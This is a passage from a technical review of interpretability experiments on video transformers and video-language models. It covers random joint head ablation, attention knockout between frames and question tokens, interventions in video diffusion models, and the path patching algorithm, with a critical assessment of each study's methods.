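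Removing a single head often has almost no effect. Other heads may serve as backups, as the OR connections in GPT-2 small seem to do, and later layers may compensate for the loss. Small effects are also hard to measure. Yang and colleagues tested action recognition on 280 videos, so each video accounts for 0.36 percentage points of accuracy. Removing a head that determines the answer for two videos changes accuracy by 0.7 points, and retraining the classifier might easily change it by as much.

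### Removing many heads at once

Random joint ablation removes large random sets of heads and estimates each head's importance from the average damage. Yang and colleagues applied it to V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2, using versions with 24 blocks of 16 heads, or 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials, they replaced the outputs of a random 96 heads with their averages and measured the drop in accuracy. The importance of head $h$ is

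$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h} \sum_{n=1}^{3000} \mathbf{1}[h \in S_n] \, D(S_n),$$

where $S_n$ is the set of heads removed in trial $n$, $D(S_n)$ is the drop in accuracy and $N_h$ is the number of trials that removed $h$, about 750.

Each of those trials also removed 95 other heads, so $I(h)$ includes a lot of damage that $h$ did not cause. This doesn't matter for the ranking if the effects simply add up. If removing head $j$ always costs $d_j$ points, the expected importance is

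$$I(h) = d_h + \frac{95}{383} \sum_{j \neq h} d_j \approx 0.75\, d_h + 0.25 \sum_j d_j.$$

The last term is the same for every head, so ranking heads by $I(h)$ is the same as ranking them by $d_h$.

The method is more useful when heads carry the same information. Suppose the model loses 20 points when two such heads are both removed, and none when only one is. In the random trials that remove the first head, the second is also missing about a quarter of the time, so the pair adds an average of 5 points to the first head's importance. It adds only 1.2 points to the importance of an unrelated head. But if four heads carried the same information, the other three would all be missing in only 1.5 per cent of the trials that remove the first. The average would fall to 0.3 points, and the ranking would probably miss all four.

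### An earlier ranking based on concepts

In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024), Kowal, Dave and colleagues had already used joint removal on units smaller than a head. They grouped the regions of 30 videos in which a head's keys were similar, first within each video and then across videos, and called each group a concept. In a VideoMAE model trained to classify actions, one concept covers an object until someone drops it, then covers both the object and the container it falls into.

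Masking one concept at a time had little effect, so they masked many random concepts across all layers and averaged the damage over thousands of trials to rank the concepts by importance. To check the ranking, they removed concepts in order and tracked accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls quickly when the most important concepts are removed first and slowly when they are removed last.

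In VideoMAE, joint masking did much better on this test than masking concepts one at a time. With the same set of concepts, removing the most important first gave a summary score of 0.157 with the joint ranking and 0.240 with the one-at-a-time ranking (lower is better). Removing the least important first gave scores of 0.607 and 0.300 (higher is better). In TCOW, a model that tracks objects while they are hidden, the two rankings performed almost equally.

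Kowal and colleagues also ranked whole heads by importance, using six classes of action in which something spills. Removing the least important third of VideoMAE's heads raised accuracy on these classes from 37.1 to 41.4 per cent, and removing half left it at 37.8 per cent. They ranked the heads on training videos and measured accuracy on separate validation videos, so the gain doesn't come from choosing heads to suit the validation videos. But the ranking covers only spills, and the model might need the removed heads for other classes in the dataset.

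### Heads that several tasks share

Yang and colleagues asked whether the heads that matter for one task also matter for others. They ranked heads on a task with ten action classes, such as throwing and folding, then removed the top or bottom quarter and tested the encoder on three other tasks. The object task uses nine activities with musical instruments. The direction task separates leftward from rightward movement, and the outcome task separates completed actions from failed or pretended ones. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

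| Encoder | Quarter removed | Action | Object | Direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Top | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| V-JEPA | Bottom | +3.9 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | Top | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
| VideoMAE | Bottom | +6.1 | −5.2 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Top | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Bottom | +12.9 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE V2 | Top | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |
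| VideoMAE V2 | Bottom | +8.6 | 0.0 | +8.9 | +3.2 |

In all four encoders, removing the top-ranked quarter of heads hurt every task. A second ranking, based on the object task, produced a new top quarter that shared 57 of its 96 heads with the old one in V-JEPA, compared with 24 expected by chance. In VideoMAE V2, the overlap was only 34 heads and the correlation between the two full rankings was 0.17, so the evidence for shared heads is much weaker in that model.

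The gains from removing the bottom quarter of heads are largest on the action task, but part of that gain is probably an artefact. Yang and colleagues appear to have used the same 280 videos to rank the heads and measure the effect of removing them, so some heads will have ranked low because removing them happened to help on those videos. The other three tasks don't have this problem, and most of their gains are smaller. Overfitting could explain some of the remaining gain, because the classifier learns from only 720 action videos, with 1,024 numbers for each. Removing heads may remove details it would otherwise have fitted by accident.

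To see what the important heads contribute, Yang and colleagues kept only half of V-JEPA's heads at a time. With the more important half, videos that the intact encoder represented similarly mostly stayed close together, and different videos stayed apart. With the less important half, the vectors for different videos pointed in increasingly similar directions in the deeper layers. This may explain why the same heads matter for unrelated tasks, since any classifier depends on the videos remaining distinguishable.

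### Local heads matter more as a group

A ranking of single heads doesn't necessarily identify the most damaging group to remove. Yang and colleagues measured how far each head looks across the picture. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $p_i$ is the position of token $i$ in the picture, the spatial attention distance is the average over clips and tokens $i$ of

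$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \lVert p_j - p_i \rVert.$$

Removing the most local quarter of V-JEPA's heads, those with the shortest attention distances, lowered action accuracy by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 for the quarter ranked most important. The two groups have limited overlap. Removing local heads also did more damage than removing the top-ranked heads in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, and about the same amount in VideoMAE.

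This is possible because the random trials almost never remove most of the local heads together. A random set of 96 heads contains about 24 of the 96 most local ones and hardly ever more than 40. If local heads can compensate for one another's removal, the trials provide little evidence about the effect of removing them all. The same would be true of any large group of interchangeable heads, so a head with a low importance score may still belong to an important group.

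Local heads may also support long-range interactions by passing information along in short steps. Yang and colleagues tested this by slightly changing the central input token and measuring the response of 52 tokens at the edge of the picture in the same time slice. Keeping only the half of the heads with the longest distances produced a stronger response in early layers, while keeping only the local half did so in deeper layers. The experiment shows that changes spread further through the local heads, but it does not show that the information being spread is useful for recognising actions.

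They then tested whether local heads need to adapt their attention to each video. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over all pairs of tokens with the same offset in time and space. This gives a fixed kernel $K_h$, much like a filter in a convolutional network. With $u_i$ for the position of token $i$ in time and space, the head's attention weights become

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{K_h(u_j - u_i)}{\sum_m K_h(u_m - u_i)}.$$

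The head still takes a weighted average of the values from the current video, but the weights are now the same for every video.

| Heads removed from V-JEPA | Share of the loss recovered by fixed kernels |
|---|---|
| Top quarter by importance | 27% |
| Most spatially local quarter | 56% |
| Most temporally local quarter | 75% |

For the spatially local heads, the kernels recover about 24 of the 43.6 points, so much of what these heads do is average over a neighbourhood regardless of what the video shows. The remaining 19 points may depend on weights that change with the video. A fixed kernel also can't follow an object that moves in a different direction in each clip, so it would be interesting to know how well the kernels do on the direction task alone.

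### How MLP layers change a head's importance

Chereddy compared whole attention and MLP outputs in ViViT. Yang and colleagues instead studied how an MLP layer affects the importance of the heads in its own block. They removed each head of V-JEPA separately and measured how much the token vectors changed, first after the attention step and then after the MLP layer. The change after the attention step was almost unrelated to the head's importance rank, with a correlation of −0.05. The correlation for the change after the MLP layer was −0.21. Rank 1 is the most important head, so a negative correlation means that larger changes go with greater importance.

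Both correlations are weak, but the difference makes sense. The size of a head's output is a poor guide to its effect because the MLP layer can suppress a large change to the token vectors and amplify a small one.

Next, they set one MLP layer's output to zero and re-estimated the importance of the heads in that block. They did this in six blocks. Some heads changed rank considerably, so a head's importance seems to depend on the MLP layer that follows it. But random variation between trials also changes ranks, and repeating the estimate with the MLP layer in place would show by how much.

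In a third experiment, they kept only the less important half of the heads and trained the MLP layers further on unlabelled video, leaving the attention weights fixed. This restored some of the lost accuracy on both actions and objects. The less important heads' outputs evidently contain information that the original MLP layers did not make easy to read. Because the training changed the network, the result shows what MLP layers can learn to do with these outputs, not what they did with them originally.

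### Suppressing local attention in V-JEPA 2

Local attention also mattered in Joseph and colleagues' experiments on V-JEPA 2. Their clips come in matched pairs, one physically possible and one impossible. The two clips are identical until a single breakpoint, after which an object in the impossible clip might vanish, change shape or suddenly reverse its path. As described earlier, probes begin to separate the two clips about a third of the way through the encoder.

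This transition occurs at the same relative depth in three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE V2, though the smaller VideoMAE V2 models don't show it reliably. Probes can read an object's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction becomes readable only at the transition. Detecting shuffled frames follows a similar pattern, while counting objects and classifying still images do not.

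In the layers around the transition, some heads have unusually short attention distances. To test whether nearby attention matters there, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby tokens. The heads could still attend to distant tokens. The table gives the effect on probes for motion direction, for possible and impossible clips, and for still images from ImageNet. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

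| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time slices | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Combined: 3 patches, 1 time slice | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The combined block removes almost all the readable information about direction. Accuracy on the physics clips falls from 78.3 to 61.7 per cent (chance is 50), while ImageNet accuracy hardly changes. The block therefore damages performance only on some tasks, which would be unlikely if it had simply broken the encoder.

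Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and physical plausibility depend on a shared mechanism, but the two tasks respond differently to blocked attention. Blocking three time slices reduces physics accuracy almost to guessing and leaves direction at 0.83, while the combined block harms direction far more than physics. Both tasks depend on attention in these layers, but they may depend on different parts of it.

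Some of the blocks are also much less local than the name suggests, because the encoder has only eight time slices. A token that can't attend to anything within three slices loses its own slice and keeps only one to four others. Blocking an equal number of distant tokens would show whether the effect depends on losing nearby tokens or just on having fewer tokens to attend to. Applying the same blocks in earlier or later layers would show whether the effect is specific to the layers around the transition.

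### What a retrained probe can and can't show

As mentioned earlier, a consistent shift in the token vectors goes unnoticed if the experimenter retrains the probe after an ablation. The same is true of any invertible linear change. Suppose the intact encoder produces an average token $s$, and a linear probe computes the score $w^\top s + b$. An ablation changes the vector to $As + c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The original probe may now fail completely, but a new probe with

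$$w' = (A^{-1})^\top w, \qquad b' = b - w'^\top c$$

produces exactly the same scores as before. Retraining can therefore hide any change of this kind, however large.

A retrained probe can also switch to another source. If two heads both encode direction and the original probe relies on the first, removing that head ruins the original probe's predictions, but a retrained probe can learn to use the second head and predict just as accurately. Running both protocols shows whether the original probe relies on a head and whether direction can still be decoded without it.

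| Original probe after the ablation | Retrained probe | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | Still accurate | The readout did not need the head |
| Fails | Still accurate | The information remains, in another form or from another source |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can no longer read the information |

Yang and colleagues retrained the probe for every ablation, so their large losses are strong evidence that the information became harder to read. Their small losses are harder to interpret, because a classifier trained on the intact encoder might have lost much more.

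The February 2026 preprint by Joseph and colleagues (later published at ICML) doesn't specify whether they retrained the probes after blocking attention. If they did, the fall in $R^2$ from 0.97 to 0.14 means direction was no longer linearly readable. If they kept the original probes, direction might still be present in a different form.

Kowal and colleagues avoided the question by keeping each model's trained prediction head fixed. For a self-supervised encoder, the nearest equivalent would be to keep its original predictor or decoder and measure how much an ablation worsens performance on its training task. This would test which components the intact model uses for that task, but not whether it uses them to recognise actions.

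In another experiment, Joseph and colleagues changed V-JEPA 2's internal states in layer 8 to make every clip appear to show motion towards 90 degrees. They used 20 probes to choose the change and a separate, fixed probe to check it. The fixed probe's average error relative to the target fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees, which confirms that the probes had found directions in the state that encode motion. But the fixed probe read the same layer that they had changed, so its result alone doesn't show that later layers use this information.

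### Interventions in video generators

Video generators offer a more direct test because they produce their own output. Most are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video over a series of denoising steps. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) trained probes to read physical quantities from the internal states of such models, and changing those states along the directions the probes found altered the generated video. The difficulty with generators is measuring how an intervention changes the video.

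In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the video generator Open-Sora, which has separate heads for attention across time, and tracked how strongly each of these heads concentrated on a few of the 16 frames. In one run, 16 of 448 heads became much more concentrated, while the average head became less so. Most of the concentrated heads they examined attended mainly to the same frame or to neighbouring ones, which might help keep motion smooth.

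To test this, they removed ten such heads and compared the resulting videos with those from the intact model and from a model with ten random heads removed. They had preregistered both comparisons. They measured warp error, or how poorly neighbouring frames match after correcting for estimated motion. Average warp error was between 0.0254 and 0.0285 in all three conditions, and neither difference was significant.

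The warp error results don't show that the heads are unimportant, because warp error rose with the amount of motion in the video (a correlation of about 0.91) and both ablations reduced motion. A damaged model that produces nearly still videos can therefore score better than an intact one. Ha and colleagues accept that the measure can neither establish nor rule out an effect on coherence. Comparing only videos with similar amounts of motion would be fairer, and removing more than ten heads at once would make it harder for the remaining heads to compensate.

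In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer effect by removing larger groups of heads from Wan2.1, a text-to-video model. They studied its 360 cross-attention heads, which bring information from the prompt into the video tokens. Their main example was a falling, bouncing basketball. For each head, they measured how early its attention to the word "basketball" settled on the ball's eventual path, and estimated how much the head affected the model's output along that path.

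Zeroing the heads whose attention followed the ball's path and whose estimated effect was high made the path collapse. Zeroing the heads that followed the path but had little estimated effect moved the ball's starting position slightly and left the rest of the path unchanged. A head whose attention clearly follows an object may therefore have little effect on how the object moves.

Zeroing the heads that scored low on both measures stopped the ball from moving at all. Li and colleagues suspected the heads in the first two layers, so they repeated the test with those heads left intact, and the ball's path stayed the same. So some early heads are essential for motion even though they score low on both measures.

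Li and colleagues judged the effects by looking at the videos. Most of the detailed analysis concerns this one prompt, although they report similar groups for most other prompts and random seeds they tried. Tracking the ball automatically would measure each change in its path. Zeroing random groups of heads of the same size from the same layers would show how much of the collapse is specific to the heads they identified.

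## Blocking attention between frames, question and answer

Attention blocking cuts the connections between two groups of tokens, such as the video and the question, usually in all heads of a layer. If the model's answer gets worse, the model probably needed information to pass between those groups at that depth. Removing an attention head instead stops everything that head sends, regardless of which tokens are involved.

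### What happens to the remaining weights

An experimenter cuts a connection by setting its attention score to minus infinity. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced this technique for language models in 2023 and called it attention knockout.

When we block attention to a token, the weights on the other tokens grow because they must sum to one. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If we block the first, the other two weights are divided by their sum, 0.4, and become 0.75 and 0.25.

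More generally, let $\beta$ be the total weight on the blocked tokens. Let $\bar v_B$ be the weighted average of the values at the blocked tokens and $\bar v_R$ the weighted average at the remaining ones. Blocking changes the head's result from $\beta \bar v_B + (1-\beta)\bar v_R$ to $\bar v_R$, a difference of

$$\beta\,(\bar v_R - \bar v_B).$$

Blocking therefore replaces the blocked information with more of whatever the head takes from the other tokens. If the blocked and remaining tokens carry the same information, the head's output stays the same, even if the blocked tokens had most of the weight. If the information differs and the blocked tokens had 99 per cent of the weight, the remaining tokens now count a hundred times as much, and the head may produce an output that it never normally produces. Either this unusual output or the missing information can make the answer worse.

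The rescaling can also improve an answer. When Kim and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the wrong answer option, the probability of the right one rose. They suggest that the question becomes easier without the wrong option. But part of the freed attention weight goes to the right option, which could also raise its probability. Path patching avoids the rescaling because it changes the information a path carries without blocking the path.

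### Why studies block several layers at once

Suppose the question tokens normally get the direction of a push from the video tokens in layer 12. If we block attention from the question tokens to the video tokens in that layer alone, the question tokens can still get the direction in layer 13. Kim and colleagues compared blocking attention in windows of 1, 5, 9 and 13 neighbouring layers. Blocking a single layer made little difference, but the three wider windows all lowered the probability of the answer considerably. They used nine layers for most of their experiments.

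A wide window makes the location less precise. With a nine-layer window, a drop at layer 12 means only that something between layers 8 and 16 matters. Neighbouring windows share eight of their nine layers, so the curve of effects is smooth even if the underlying change is sudden.

Information could also bypass a blocked window through earlier or later layers. To check this, Kim and colleagues blocked attention between frames from the first layer up to a given layer and, separately, from a given layer to the last. Accuracy fell substantially only when the block included early or middle layers.

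### From the frames to the question to the answer

Kim and colleagues further trained LLaVA-NeXT, a model trained on still images, on 874,000 examples of video tasks. Its image encoder processes each frame separately, so information from different frames is first combined in the language model, which has 32 layers in the main version. The questions came from TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark designed so that models can't answer from a single frame. Kim and colleagues kept only the questions the model answered correctly, then stopped video tokens from attending to earlier frames, in either the first or the second half of the layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

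| Task | What the question asks | First half blocked | Second half blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action antonym | Which of two opposite actions occurs | −24.1 | −0.5 |
| Action sequence | Which of two actions comes first | −20.2 | −0.7 |
| Scene transition | In which order two scenes appear | −18.0 | −0.8 |
| Moving direction | Which way an object moves | −44.8 | −1.7 |
| Object count | How many objects are moving at a given time | −60.8 | −1.2 |

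On questions that start at 100 per cent accuracy, guessing would lower the score by 50 points with two options and 75 with four. The first three tasks have two options, and the last two have four in the examples that Kim and colleagues give. The early block removed between a third and a half of the accuracy above guessing in the first three tasks, about 60 per cent for direction and about 80 per cent for counting. Blocking the second half is a useful control because it covers the same number of layers and barely lowers accuracy.

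Such blocks mostly did not affect the original LLaVA-NeXT, which lacked the video training. Training on video apparently taught the model to use attention between frames.

Kim and colleagues blocked attention in five layers at a time in a version of the model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, and measured the effect on the action antonym task. Blocking attention between frames lowered the probability of the answer by about 11 per cent of its original value, both in layers 6 to 10 and in layers 11 to 15. Blocking the question's attention to the video had the largest effect in layers 11 to 15 (29 per cent), and blocking the last token's attention to the question had the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 (28 per cent). This order suggests that the model first compares frames, then passes the result to the question tokens and finally to the last token.

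Most of the information that reaches the last token comes from the words of the correct option. On the first three tasks, it travels mainly directly from the video to that option. For direction and counting, it first passes through the part of the question that names the object, much as Kang and colleagues found for the locations of objects in still images.

The route also depends on the format. Without answer options, the last token collects information from the video both directly and through the question. In longer answers, the verbs already written collect some of this information instead, and the last token relies on them more as the answer grows.

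### What suppressing 58 per cent of the connections means

Kim and colleagues then kept only the routes that had seemed important. In the 7-billion-parameter model, these were attention between frames in layers 6 to 15, from question to video in layers 6 to 20, and from the last token to the question in layers 16 to 25. This left 10.8 million of 25.7 million connections, suppressing the other 58 per cent. Accuracy fell from 51.5 to 51.2 per cent on TVBench and from 30.2 to 29.2 per cent on TOMATO, another benchmark about time. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen connections lowered accuracy to 40.1 per cent on TVBench and 23.1 per cent on TOMATO.

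TOMATO is a fairer test than TVBench because Kim and colleagues chose the layers using TVBench's action antonym task. Random blocking is a rather weak comparison because it can also cut connections among the words of the question.

Most of the 58 per cent comes from a single kind of connection. Eight frames form 28 pairs, and each pair has 144 × 144 connections, so the number of connections between frames in each layer is

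$$28 \cdot 144^2 = 580{,}608.$$

Blocking attention between frames in the 22 layers outside layers 6 to 15 removes about 12.8 million connections, or 86 per cent of all those suppressed. The experiment mainly confirms that the model can do without these connections.

### Information gathered in the last frame

*Causality Matters* applies the same technique to the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using windows of five layers. The model receives 8 frames and merges neighbouring ones into 4 time slices. The questions come from TempCompass, a benchmark that covers actions, speed, direction, changes in objects and the order of events.

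The stages occur in the same order. Blocking attention between slices has its largest effect around layer 10, where it lowers the probability of the right answer by 4 to 6 percentage points. Blocking the question's attention to the video has its largest effect around layer 15. Stopping the last token from attending to the question lowers that probability by more than 40 points in two of the four question formats, while stopping it from attending to the video has almost no effect.

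The study also tested which slice the question tokens need by letting them attend to only one of the four. On multiple-choice questions, scores fell by more than 8 points when the tokens could attend only to the first slice, but usually by less than 2 when they could attend only to the last. The paper concludes that information about time builds up across the frames and collects in the last one. Causal attention makes this possible because only tokens in the last slice can attend to the whole video.

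This test covered only five layers at a time, so the question tokens could still attend to the other slices in the remaining layers. When they could attend only to the last slice throughout layers 10 to 20, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 66.5 to 64.1 per cent. On NExT-QA, a benchmark about causes and the order of events, it fell from 75.1 to 71.9 per cent. The last slice carries much of what the model needs in these layers, but not all of it. Repeating the test on layers 10 to 20 with only the first slice would show how much of this accuracy depends on which slice is used.

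Another experiment reversed the videos for yes-or-no questions whose correct answer depends on the order of frames. This reversed the pattern, so that allowing only the last slice lowered the probability of the "ground-truth" answer most, and allowing only the first raised it. The paper doesn't specify whether the ground truth is the correct answer for the original video or for the reversed one. If it is the answer for the original video, the result supports the paper's account, because the last slice would now contain evidence for the opposite answer. If it is the answer for the reversed video, the result counts against that account.

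The last slice seems to need information from far back in the clip, but not from the whole picture. The study compared two limits on what video tokens could attend to, both allowing the last slice about 300 earlier tokens. Performance fell by less than 1 point when tokens could attend to the same area in all earlier slices, and fell more when they could attend to the entire previous slice but nothing before it.

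### Three kinds of blocking

Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They gave 32 frames per video to four models with about 7 billion parameters each (LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision) and blocked three kinds of attention separately:

- temporal attention, between tokens of different frames
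- spatial attention, between tokens of the same frame
- language-to-video attention, from the text tokens to the video tokens

Blocking either temporal or spatial attention in every layer lowered accuracy only slightly. Blocking language-to-video attention in every layer left the models with 48 to 70 per cent of their original accuracy. They kept that much because guessing and general knowledge are enough to answer some of the questions.

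Gou and colleagues conclude that these models understand space and time mainly through text tokens retrieving information from the video, rather than through attention among video tokens. However, they blocked temporal and spatial attention only one at a time. A video token without temporal attention can still collect information from its own frame, and one without spatial attention can still collect it from earlier frames, which often show nearly the same scene. If each kind of attention can make up for the loss of the other, as in the OR network described earlier, both will look unnecessary. Blocking both together would test this.

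The study's findings on when text tokens depend on the video match those of the other two. Blocking language-to-video attention after the first 60 per cent of the layers made little difference. Gou and colleagues also blocked attention in windows of four layers and found that this did far more harm at a few layers, such as 12 to 16, than elsewhere. They label each window by its last layer, whereas Kim and colleagues use the middle one, so the layer numbers in the two studies don't correspond exactly.

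These results suggest a way to save computation. Gou and colleagues blocked attention between frames in the first 8 layers of LLaVA-Video and removed the video tokens after layer 18. This cut attention computation to 37.1 per cent of the original. Accuracy fell from 62.4 to 60.0 per cent on Video-MME, a benchmark with videos of up to an hour, and from 61.1 to 60.8 per cent on MVBench, which uses short clips.

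### Is attention between frames important?

The three studies measured the effect of blocking attention between frames in different ways.

| Questions | Frames | Layers blocked | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVBench | 8 | First half | Accuracy on questions first answered correctly | Falls by 18 to 61 points |
| TempCompass | 8, merged into 4 | Five at a time | Probability of the right answer | Falls by 4 to 6 points at most affected layers |
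| Video-MME, MVBench, EgoSchema | 32 | All | Accuracy on all questions | Falls slightly |

Gou and colleagues blocked attention in every layer, including the first half, so their intervention was more severe than Kim and colleagues'. The choice of layers therefore can't explain why Gou and colleagues found a smaller effect.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. If a model answers 55 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and blocking attention flips one answer in five at random, the model loses 11 right answers and gains 9. Accuracy on all questions falls by 2 points, but accuracy on the 55 questions it originally answered correctly falls by 20. This could explain a large part of the gap on two-option tasks. It is less likely to explain the 60.8-point drop in object counting, because with four options most changes to a wrong answer leave it wrong.

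The choice of benchmark probably matters too. Kim and colleagues blocked attention between frames in one model on two kinds of question from Video-MME. Questions about actions showed a clear drop. Questions about space showed a much smaller drop on average, though it varied widely from question to question. With another model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, the effect was also smaller on long videos than on the short clips of TVBench. Many of the questions that Gou and colleagues used may not require comparing frames. But MVBench is meant to test temporal reasoning, and its drop was still small. It covers 20 tasks, so the average could hide large drops in a few of them.

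The effect of blocking attention between frames also depends on the model. Kim and colleagues found that, on the same task, blocking it in the first five layers lowered the probability of the answer by 65 per cent in VideoLLaMA3-7B but by only 4 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. Gou and colleagues tested none of the models that Kim and colleagues used, so differences between models could account for part of the conflict.

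Attention between frames is therefore important for some questions in some models, so the claim that video-language models hardly need it is too general. All three studies found that little depends on it in the later layers. To settle the remaining disagreement, one could run the models from Gou and colleagues on TVBench, block attention between frames in all layers, and report accuracy both on all questions and on those the models answered correctly before blocking.

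### A vision encoder that keeps frames apart

These experiments block attention only inside the language model, so their results also depend on whether the vision encoder has already compared the frames. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) inspected the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model used in *Causality Matters*, and found no attention between time slices.

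The encoder first merges neighbouring frames into slices. For an input with two slices and 2,048 tokens, it divides the tokens into 32 windows of 64, none of which spans both slices. Attention between slices was 0.0 per cent in all 32 encoder layers, even the four that nominally have full attention. The encoder's mask rules this attention out, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of clips.

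The merging step adds little information about change because it applies nearly identical filters to the two frames (cosine similarity 0.996), which roughly averages them. In this model, only the language model can compare moments further apart than two neighbouring frames.

This makes the modest drop of 4 to 6 points in *Causality Matters* more informative, because comparisons between slices in the encoder can't explain why it is so small. Either other layers of the language model make up for the five blocked ones, or the question tokens compare the slices themselves. A model with an encoder like V-JEPA 2, which uses joint attention across the clip, could give its language model tokens that already describe motion. Blocking attention between frames in the language model might then do little harm, even if the answer depended on comparing frames.

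A probe on the encoder's output could nevertheless tell forward from reversed videos with 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The encoder had no attention between slices, but the probe received their features in order, so it could compare them itself.

Sethuraman and colleagues probed the last video token inside the language model. The probe's accuracy was 67.9 per cent in layer 9 and 51.4 per cent in layer 18. They conclude that the language model overrides the information about direction. But the blocking experiments suggest that the question tokens may already contain this information by layer 18, which a probe on the last video token would not detect.

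Sethuraman and colleagues also link the encoder's mask to a behavioural failure. They cut images into quarters and showed them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B either together in one grid or one per frame. The model answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly with the grid but only 4 per cent with separate frames. They argue that the encoder causes this failure because it can't relate the frames. However, they also say the model succeeds with the grid because its language model can relate windows that the encoder kept apart. The mask alone therefore doesn't explain why the language model can't do the same for windows from different frames.

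### Does temporal information fade before the answer?

Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, argue that models form a useful representation of order in their middle-to-late layers and then partly lose it. They ran three models on 50 TempCompass videos, forwards and backwards, with questions whose answer changes when the video is reversed. If $h_\ell$ is the state of the last token after layer $\ell$, they measured

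$$\hat\tau_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{forward}} - h_\ell^{\text{reversed}} \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{forward}} \rVert}.$$

In all three models, this relative difference rises, peaks in the middle-to-late layers and then declines. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it peaks at layer 20 of 28. The peak is much lower when the same videos are paired with a question about whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, or about the number of days in a week. Its height therefore depends on the question, and not just on differences between the two videos.

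To test whether the peak matters for the answer, Shin and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to any earlier token, using windows of 3, 9 or 7 layers depending on the model. The probability of the right answer fell most for windows around the peak. But this blocks attention to the question and answer options as well as the video, so the result shows that the answer depends on information the last token gets from earlier tokens at this depth, but not whether that information is about time.

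The ratio can decline after the peak without any loss of information. If the difference keeps a length of 20 while the state's length grows from 100 to 400, the ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The last layers may also discard details about the video once the model has reached a "yes" or "no". Shin and colleagues show an example in which a middle layer favours the right answer for the reversed video and later layers overturn it, but one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

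They also tried to reverse the decline. They took the difference between the forward and reversed states at the peak, scaled it, and added it to the last token in each later layer. Average accuracy on TempCompass rose from 73.4 to 75.6 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 77.1 to 78.0 in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 70.9 to 73.6 in InternVL2.5-8B.

Subtracting the difference had a much larger effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy fell by 36.3 points on questions about changes in objects, 27.4 on order and 12.6 on direction, but by less than 1 point on actions and speed. This test is closely related to activation patching, because subtracting the whole difference at the peak layer would turn the forward state into the reversed one, which is the same as patching the last token. The drops are good evidence that the difference carries information about order and that the model can use it.

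The gains from adding the difference are weaker evidence that fading causes errors. In Gemma4-12B, the difference peaks at layer 46 of 48, which leaves almost no room for fading, yet the method still raised accuracy from 70.6 to 72.4 per cent. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, matching the added amount to the measured decline worked barely better than adding the same amount in every later layer (75.6 against 75.4 per cent). The method may help because it amplifies the difference between the two orders, whether or not that difference had faded. Measuring the difference along the direction that separates "yes" from "no" would show whether the part that determines the answer also shrinks in the last layers.

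## Path patching as a test of one route between components

When patching an attention head changes the model's output, the head may have affected it directly, through a later component, or both. Activation patching can't distinguish these cases because every later component responds to the patch. Path patching changes what the head sends to one chosen receiver and leaves its other routes unchanged.

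Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look the same under activation patching. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also reads A's output and strengthens or weakens its effect. If patching A lowers the logit difference by 4, A might contribute all 4 through B, or contribute 6 directly while B cancels 2.

### The algorithm

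Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of a small language model. Their version is a form of noising:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted inputs and save the internal states from both runs.
2. Run the clean input again, but give the sender its corrupted output. Hold the other attention heads at their clean outputs, so that they can't pass the change on. Save the input that now reaches the receiver.
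3. Run the clean input once more with the sender back at its clean output. Change only the receiver's input, using the one saved in step 2. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual, and measure the output.

The receiver can also be the final residual state, from which the model computes its logits. The result is then the sender's direct effect.

Whether an effect counts as "direct" depends on which components stay frozen in step 2. Wang and colleagues froze the other heads but let MLP layers and layer normalisation respond, so they counted a head's effect on the logits through an MLP layer as direct. A stricter version also freezes the MLP layers, so the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream. Testing whether a head directly feeds a particular MLP layer requires the stricter version, because otherwise the signal may reach that layer through other MLP layers.

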